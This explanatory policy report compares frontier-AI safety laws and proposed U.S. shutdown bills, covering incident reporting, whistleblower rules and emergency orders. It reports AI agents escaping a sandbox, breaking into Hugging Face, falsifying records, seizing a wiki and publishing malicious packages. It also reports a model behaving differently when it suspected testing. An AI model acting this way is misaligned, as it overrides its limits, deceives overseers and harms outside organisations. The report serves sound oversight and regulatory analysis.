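Monitoring after release would also work for AI, at least for hosted models. Makers of medical devices in every class have to report adverse events, and a similar duty would suit a developer that can see how customers use its model and can withdraw it. Prompt reporting matters, as the late news of the Medicare portal incident showed. But FDA's proposal to accept less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards would be dangerous for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. A law copied from the device rules would also fail to cover developers' internal use of their own models.

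Medical AI tools have a narrow intended use, and this is the main thing that does not carry over to frontier models. FDA can check whether a tool finds bleeding in adults' brain scans because the maker has stated that purpose. A frontier model has no comparable list of tasks, and developers train new versions partly hoping they will do things the old ones couldn't. A plan can set limits only for changes that somebody has thought of.

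Outcomes are also much harder to measure than in health care. Doctors can usually confirm a brain bleed with a second scan or an operation, and 400 cases were enough to estimate the scan tool's success rate to within a few percentage points. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in about one of every 23,500 test runs. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one break-in, and would have to reproduce the conditions that led to the earlier ones. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in a test may also be a poor guide to its behaviour outside one, because it reasoned about whether its surroundings were real before deciding what to do. The brain-scan tool gives the same answer whether or not anyone is testing it.

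## What must frontier developers do under the laws now in force?

Legislators have so far mostly required each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, because a frontier model has no single purpose to test it against. California did this first, in SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that copy much of its wording. The EU's rules on general-purpose models formally require more, but they also rely heavily on documents that the companies write.

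### Holding a company to its own rules

*California SB 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

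The company must then comply with its framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

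California could legislate quickly because it did not have to decide which tests a model should pass. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without setting particular standards. The largest developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so legislators could make this practice mandatory. A developer can also rewrite its framework within weeks if a new model behaves unexpectedly, while changing a technical rule in a statute would require another bill.

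The obvious weakness is that each company decides what to promise, so when two companies behave identically, the law can penalise only the one that promised more. Suppose developer A's framework commits it to stopping any hacking test within an hour of an alert that an agent has reached the internet, while developer B's commits it only to reviewing alerts and responding appropriately. At both companies, the on-call staff see such an alert and let the test run for another week. A has broken its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. B has probably complied, since its staff did review the alert.

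Publicity limits this problem somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publicly explain why. But the company can redact trade secrets, and few customers will read a safety framework before buying a chatbot subscription. The internal-use summaries have the same weakness. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a commentary by the legal research institute LawAI that also covers SB 53, points out that a developer only has to send California the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can disclose less by assessing less.

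New York may be able to demand more. The framework duties in the two states are worded slightly differently, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Officials could use the stricter wording and this power to reject a framework as vague as developer B's. It is not yet known whether they will, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

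Article 55 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties that apply whatever the developer has promised. A developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. It may rely on the EU's Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. The Commission could argue that Developer B failed to mitigate the risk by leaving the test running, whereas California's attorney general has no comparable argument under SB 53.

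### How California arrived at SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. States Newsroom's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes his objection that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. He also wrote that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and worried about the effect on innovation. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reports that New York's sponsors later took a narrower approach to matters including a mandatory "kill switch" and developers' liability.

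Over the following year, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models wrote a report that stressed empirical research and a balance between benefits and risks. The legislature credited the group's principles in the findings of SB 53. This bill replaced most of the earlier bill's prescriptions with disclosure requirements, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called it a blueprint for other states, especially without a comprehensive federal framework.

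Industry groups opposed SB 53 as well. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told States Newsroom that it was "overly prescriptive" and "untethered to measurable standards". California would have struggled to meet both complaints, since a standard precise enough to measure would have been more prescriptive. Newsom's point about small models remains a fair criticism of the law he signed, which still uses a computing threshold. LawAI expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to overtake today's frontier models fairly soon. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it. The law leaves the state's Department of Technology to recommend better definitions each year from January 2027.

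New York narrowed its law in much the same way. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing any model they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", so she agreed changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the text with one modelled on California's and removed the ban on release.

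By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the ten topics almost word for word and adds an annual independent audit. The governor signed the act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

### The four laws side by side

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
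|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
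| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Access to or theft of weights, or loss of control, that kills or injures; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same four categories | Same four categories |
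| How soon | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Who receives the report | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
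| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The penalties differ far more than the duties. In the EU, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the maximum for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. A penalty that size is unlikely to change a very profitable developer's plans, though the developer may still dislike being publicly sued by a state. In all three states, every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalties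 for failing to report apply only to large ones.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Neither state requires officials to judge whether the model is safe before accepting the statement.

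According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first count as large, whichever is later, and must give the auditor access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, they must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

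The audit would only partly solve the problem of weak promises, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. Developer B would probably pass that check. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. Before OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue in June 2026, a good auditor might have asked who could order a test to stop, and on what evidence.

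### Staff who raise concerns

Officials usually can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it, but the company's employees often can. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem, but not reports to a newspaper.

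If an employee sues over, for example, her dismissal, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can order temporary relief during the case and, if she wins, make the company pay her legal fees.

These rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains an internal software server and finds that AI agents have been leaving each other notes on it may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still covers her if she reports a violation, but perhaps not if she reports something alarming but legal.

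California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates for the person who complained and quarterly reports to directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly credits Illinois with going beyond California here. If anything, California's protection is stronger, because the Illinois section lacks California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees and leaves more to the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions, which is a serious omission in a law that depends on companies to report their own failures.

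### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI worked out on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. New York's law would not take effect for more than five months, and Illinois had enacted its law two weeks earlier. California's SB 53 required OpenAI to tell the Office of Emergency Services about the breach if it was a "critical safety incident". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude that the breach arguably did not meet the definition of that term, which is identical in all three states.

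Three of the four categories require injury, death or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Outside investigators later found falsified records, which strengthen the case for deception, but lawyers could argue about whether fooling an automatic scorer amounts to deceiving the developer. The condition about testing is easier to meet, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not planned an attack on a real company. The last condition, that the breach demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to meet because the breach did so little damage by the law's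 standards.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that no public data shows whether the internal model that did most of the damage was above that threshold. A cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to file a report, since the form requires very little information. But California would have struggled to prove a violation if the company hadn't filed one. Somebody has to investigate an incident to know whether it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, but SB 53 requires a report only after the developer has concluded that it does.

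Even a mandatory report would have told California little, because it need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and whether the company had seen similar incidents before, which it had, going back to May. Corrections are optional, so a company that first misjudged what its agents were trying to do, as OpenAI did, would not have to amend its report. The statute also does not require the developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model.

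### The EU's definition and the purposive reading

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though EU law may not have required it to. Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems, such as a finished hiring tool, and not for the general-purpose models they are built on. LawAI's explanation is that legislators added the rules on models late and never adapted the definition to cover them.

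An incident is serious under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the four kinds of harm in the table. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health in the Hugging Face incident, nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently grave violation of fundamental rights, and the company does not yet count as critical infrastructure in EU law. The fourth kind is serious harm to property, but "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents took credentials, data and code. (SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but this makes little difference because the damage must exceed $1 billion.) In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk systems and not reports under Article 55.

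LawAI replies that the provision should be read in light of its purpose, since the EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's objectives and context as well as its wording. This reporting duty is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks that only the developers can see, and a definition that leaves out most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose. The Commission takes a similar view in its guidelines on the model rules, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. They give cyberattacks and the self-exfiltration of a model's weights as examples.

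The guidelines do not obviously cover the attack on Hugging Face, because its servers were neither OpenAI's model nor OpenAI's infrastructure. LawAI argues that the word "self-exfiltration" shows that a model can be the attacker, but this argument is rather thin, because a model that copies its own weights is also the thing taken. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, supports LawAI better. It requires a report if the involvement of a developer's model "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, which describes the Hugging Face case well.

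Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court. If the Commission fined a developer for failing to report an attack like this one, the developer could argue that it should not pay for breaching a duty the legislature never wrote down. A court might well accept the purposive reading, which makes good sense of the law as a whole, but it would be safer to amend the definition.

The AI Act might also not apply to an unreleased model. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, argues that Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which left no clear channel for reporting this case to the AI Office. LawAI answers that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the attack began. A model can trigger the reporting duty by contributing indirectly, and the report must then cover every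 model that played a significant part. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* also stresses that Sol was on sale in Europe.

That argument works for this breach only because OpenAI happened to run a few of the agents on a model other than the internal one. If it had run them all on the internal model, the attack could have been just as harmful, but the case for a mandatory report would have been much weaker. The most capable models are often unreleased, so this gap is arguably a bigger problem than the wording about property.

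Ordinary data-protection law may have applied more simply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that British and EU law define a personal data breach by a failure of security, so a breach can occur even if no human carried out the attack. If the data taken from Hugging Face included personal data, the company may have had its own duty to notify a regulator. But such a notice would mainly describe what happened to the data and explain little about why 700 agents joined an attack.

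### Incidents that regulators might never have heard about

Other cases show how much reporting depends on the company's goodwill. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the June incident at the Australian government's health portal.

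OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and later that month a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the company had filed a report. The law requires reporting "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

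OpenAI may have reported the wiki because it had become public, or because it now reads its duties more broadly than it did in May. But a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so LawAI wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Developers would then not benefit from failing to look for them.

LawAI also proposes that the EU protect companies that report. The Commission already does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but aviation regulators go further, with a safe harbour that shields those who report from sanctions. A similar safe harbour for AI companies would probably produce more reports, but it could also let a reckless company avoid sanctions by filing a form. A narrower version could protect prompt, complete reports of near misses and leave the Commission free to act when someone was hurt.

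### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model and, since August 2026, fine its developer. It can also fine a company that gives it incomplete information, which is useful when a regulator depends on the company for its facts. Regnier said of the wiki report that such filings "are not just a tick-box" and that the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI. TNW reported no enforcement step at the time.

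In the United States, no penalty under SB 53 has been reported, and New York's law does not take effect until January. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC has no frontier-AI statute to enforce, but it does enforce a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company ignored its own published safety framework, the FTC could use that framework as evidence against the company.

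California has begun to fix its law through Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, which directs state officials to recommend amendments, including a new definition of "critical safety incident" that covers a breach like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI has proposed replacing much of the present test with events that a company can observe. Under its proposal, developers would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure, even if no one was hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, and officials could compel records and testimony.

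Under that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the breach. It might have had to report much earlier, because its agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May. But developers might also send officials hundreds of reports of agents getting round minor restrictions. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a brief notice during an incident and the details afterwards, and leave less urgent events for a periodic report. California would still need people able to understand the reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no power to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

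## Could a government order a dangerous AI system to be shut down?

None of the three state laws lets the official who receives an incident report order the developer to switch the model off. Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the federal government that power. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Rep. Ted Lieu, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model, even an unreleased one.

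### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of a trained model to produce outputs;
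- cut off all users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the whole system down.

Stopping inference is probably the most useful of these against agents. An agent needs a new output from the model for every step it takes, so when the company's servers stop producing outputs, every agent running on them stops, however many there are.

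Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, or disable one capability, such as running code. The Secretary only has to consider these measures, so the final rule could omit them. Companies might also have to comply with the rule three months before they saw CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, because CISA would have 180 days to publish them.

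Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill counts concealment as an incident, so the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt if an agent hides its work from a monitor. But if the danger is that criminals could use an obedient model to build a weapon, the Secretary would probably have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

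A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review. This check is worthwhile because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July after repairing the server, and its agents were back on the internet the next day.

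The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the higher fine would cost it more than a third of its revenue until it complied.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred. The potential harm must be much larger than under Lieu's bill, because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

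The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the finding must also include the results of applying them to the developer's case.

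The table follows an order through the latest dates the bill allows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy and a statement of the basis for it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide an application made on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
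| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of demonstrating that "adequate evidence" supports it. Section 8 does not define that phrase, and the Secretary may choose the hearing officer. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. An order could therefore last for years, but the Secretary would have to justify it about four times a year. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions, and must report to Congress on the use of these powers at least twice a year.

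Courts can't review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington must then set a timetable within ten days, and it can overturn the final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no judge ever considers whether the evidence supported it. The Secretary can't issue another on the same facts, but 45 days is long enough to ruin a product launch. The delay in court review is arguably the most serious defect in section 8, and Congress could fix it by allowing a quick review after the first week or two.

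A developer that violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully violates one can go to prison for up to ten years, and executives may fear prison more than the fine.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act began with three sponsors from each party. According to a release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, Republican sponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment in support of the bill. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. In September, the House bill's record still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

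Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The reported changes concern state law, incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps to build new AI. The full revised text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the orders described here come from the July bill.

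Congress had passed neither bill by early December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as still acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump, who in September opposed slowing AI development, could therefore block either bill.

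### What governments can already do

The US government has already forced a frontier model offline without either bill. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the release. Officials seem to have turned to export law because they had no direct power to block a model.

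Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. They can also apply inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there may count as a "deemed export". The directive therefore depended on who was using the models, although the government was worried about what Fable 5 could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not itself order a general shutdown.

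A company that could check nationality would have kept the models running for every American, including criminals. If OpenAI had received the same kind of directive during the attack on Hugging Face, it would have had to block its foreign engineers from using the model, but the agents could have continued.

Anthropic also complained that the only evidence it had received was a verbal account of the technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Because the directive gave no details, outsiders could not judge who was right.

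A FRONTIER Act order would have had to describe the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restrictions. If Anthropic had applied to the Secretary the next day to lift the order, it would have been entitled to an answer by 27 June, three days before the government relented. But the suspension lasted only 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered all of it without ordinary court review.

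The bill would also restrict improvisation of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed the section, though an official might still get around it by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage. The clause would also override other laws on the same ground unless they expressly refer to section 8. Lieu's Kill Switch Act doesn't, so the clause could interfere with it, and Congress will have to reconcile the two bills if it wants both.

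In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a serious systemic risk it found in an evaluation. Its AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its requests.

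Article 93 sets no minimum number of deaths and no expiry date, so in those respects it is broader than either American bill. But it has no separate procedure for emergencies, so it suits a negotiation over weeks better than an attack in progress. It also applies mainly to the European market, so the Commission could stop a company from selling a model in Germany, but the company could keep using it in California.

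### A model that misbehaves before release

The known cases have occurred during internal testing, so a hypothetical set there is a fair test of both bills. In this example, a developer that earns billions from its public models is testing a new one. Agents running on it get past the network controls, reach the open internet and falsify their records.

The Kill Switch Act might not apply to the unreleased model. It covers a company that operates a sufficiently expensive AI system, makes "such technology" available to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, the model doesn't meet the last two conditions, since nobody outside the company can use it and it has earned nothing. If the phrase means expensive AI systems in general, the company qualifies through its public models, and its duties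 arguably extend to the unreleased one.

The broader reading is more sensible. The narrow one would also have exempted Fable 5 when the government acted in June 2026, because the model had no revenue in 2025, and it would exempt almost any other model in its first year on sale. A court might well reject it for that reason, but a company facing $20 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue for it. A company that used its only frontier model internally and never sold it would be exempt on either reading. The Secretary has to update the definitions every year and could try to close this gap, although a court might doubt that "updating" a definition includes removing one of its main conditions. Congress could avoid the argument by adding internal use to the bill.

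The unclear exemption for testing is a second obstacle. The bill exempts red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. That definition would help the government once the agents had reached the internet, but the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining the phrase.

The FRONTIER Act expressly covers development and internal use, and its emergency orders have no revenue condition. The difficulty here is showing that the danger is large enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have to show a material risk that they would go on to do something far worse. That is arguable, though not certain, because about 700 agents cooperated in an attack that none of them had been told to make.

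Section 8 lets the Secretary make an order conditional on safeguards instead of stopping the whole project. For example, the Secretary could forbid hacking tests with internet access unless a person was monitoring them live and could end them. Such an order would have dealt with most of what went wrong at OpenAI while letting other research continue.

Either Secretary would also need to know about the problem in time. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and had halted all use of the model by 25 July. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report, so if that period had begun on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, ten days after the model was off. An order would have been far more useful between the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, when the company had evidence of trouble but carried on. The FRONTIER Act might produce some earlier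 warnings, because the private verifiers it would license must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What an order can't reach

Both bills work best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If the weights are public, the developer can stop only its own copy. The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, related companies, and people who know about the order and act in concert with them. A website that kept distributing the files after learning of the order might be bound, but a stranger who had downloaded them a month earlier probably would not.

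The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider how companies make their weights available when updating its definitions. If the Secretary used this to cover developers of open-weight models, those developers would have to be able to shut down copies they do not control. That is impossible, so the rule would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of the most expensive models. Congress may want such a ban, but it should debate it openly. An order under the FRONTIER Act could address the problem earlier by stopping a developer from publishing the weights while still allowing it to host the model.

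Theft creates a worse problem because the thief has no reason to cooperate. If the government orders the developer to shut down the original, the stolen copy keeps working and defenders may lose a tool. Hugging Face had to investigate the July break-in with an open-weight model because commercial models would not process the attack code. After a theft, it would usually make more sense to leave the original running for defenders and look for the servers that run the stolen copy.

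Those servers may be in another country. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", which helps little against a company whose own government refuses to assist. The US government has more influence over chips. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that Chinese developers used to rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such rules can make it harder to train or run a powerful model, but they work too slowly to end an attack already under way.

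Shutting down a model also leaves behind whatever its agents have made. At OpenAI, responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 other people's systems, and turning off Mythos 5 would not have removed it. A shutdown order should therefore also require finding and cleaning up what agents leave behind. The Kill Switch Act's requirement to preserve activity records would help investigators do this, but neither bill's emergency provisions expressly require the cleanup.

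### Misuse, false alarms and lost service

An official with these powers could use them to punish a company or favour its rival. The FRONTIER Act would give the office of Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, the power to suspend a frontier model. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions about a company suspected of smuggling chips, though nobody has established that they did.

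The FRONTIER Act's main protections against misuse are written reasons, early notice to Congress and automatic expiry. An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and if the Secretary does not reply within five days, the request is denied. But the company can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, without waiting for a second order. A better law would combine that early access to a court with the FRONTIER Act's time limits.

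False alarms are likely even with honest officials, because they will have to act on incomplete evidence. Roughly, an order is worth making when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm the order would prevent, and C is the cost of the order. Take a possible harm of $1 billion and a total shutdown that costs customers $50 million a day. Over 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, the shutdown costs $900 million, so the Secretary would need to be more than 90% sure. If disabling only the model's hacking abilities costs $5 million a day and prevents the same harm, 9% is enough. Real cases are harder, since officials can't put a reliable price on lives and a partial measure may fail. But the example shows why the milder measures in the Kill Switch Act should be compulsory for companies to build, and not merely something for the Secretary to consider.

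A sudden shutdown could hurt people who were never at risk from the model, for example if a hospital uses it to sort emergency patients or a utility uses it to balance its grid. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider this risk, and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, but its orders can exempt particular users, so the Secretary could leave a hospital connected while cutting off everyone else.

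An earlier version will not always help. It may have the same flaw, or it may give different answers to a hospital that has adjusted its procedures to the newer model. The Kill Switch Act also doesn't require companies or their customers to rehearse a shutdown. CISA could ask companies to switch a few willing customers to the backup for an hour each year and report what broke. Hospitals already test their emergency generators this way, and it would be much better to discover a faulty backup during a planned test than during a real shutdown.

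## Should dangerous AI need a licence, or be banned?

A shutdown order only helps once somebody has noticed a danger, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Some lawmakers would therefore require developers to get permission first, or ban the most dangerous systems. Neither Congress nor any of the three states with frontier-AI laws has done either. The nearest federal equivalent is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

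### What happens when nobody is sure

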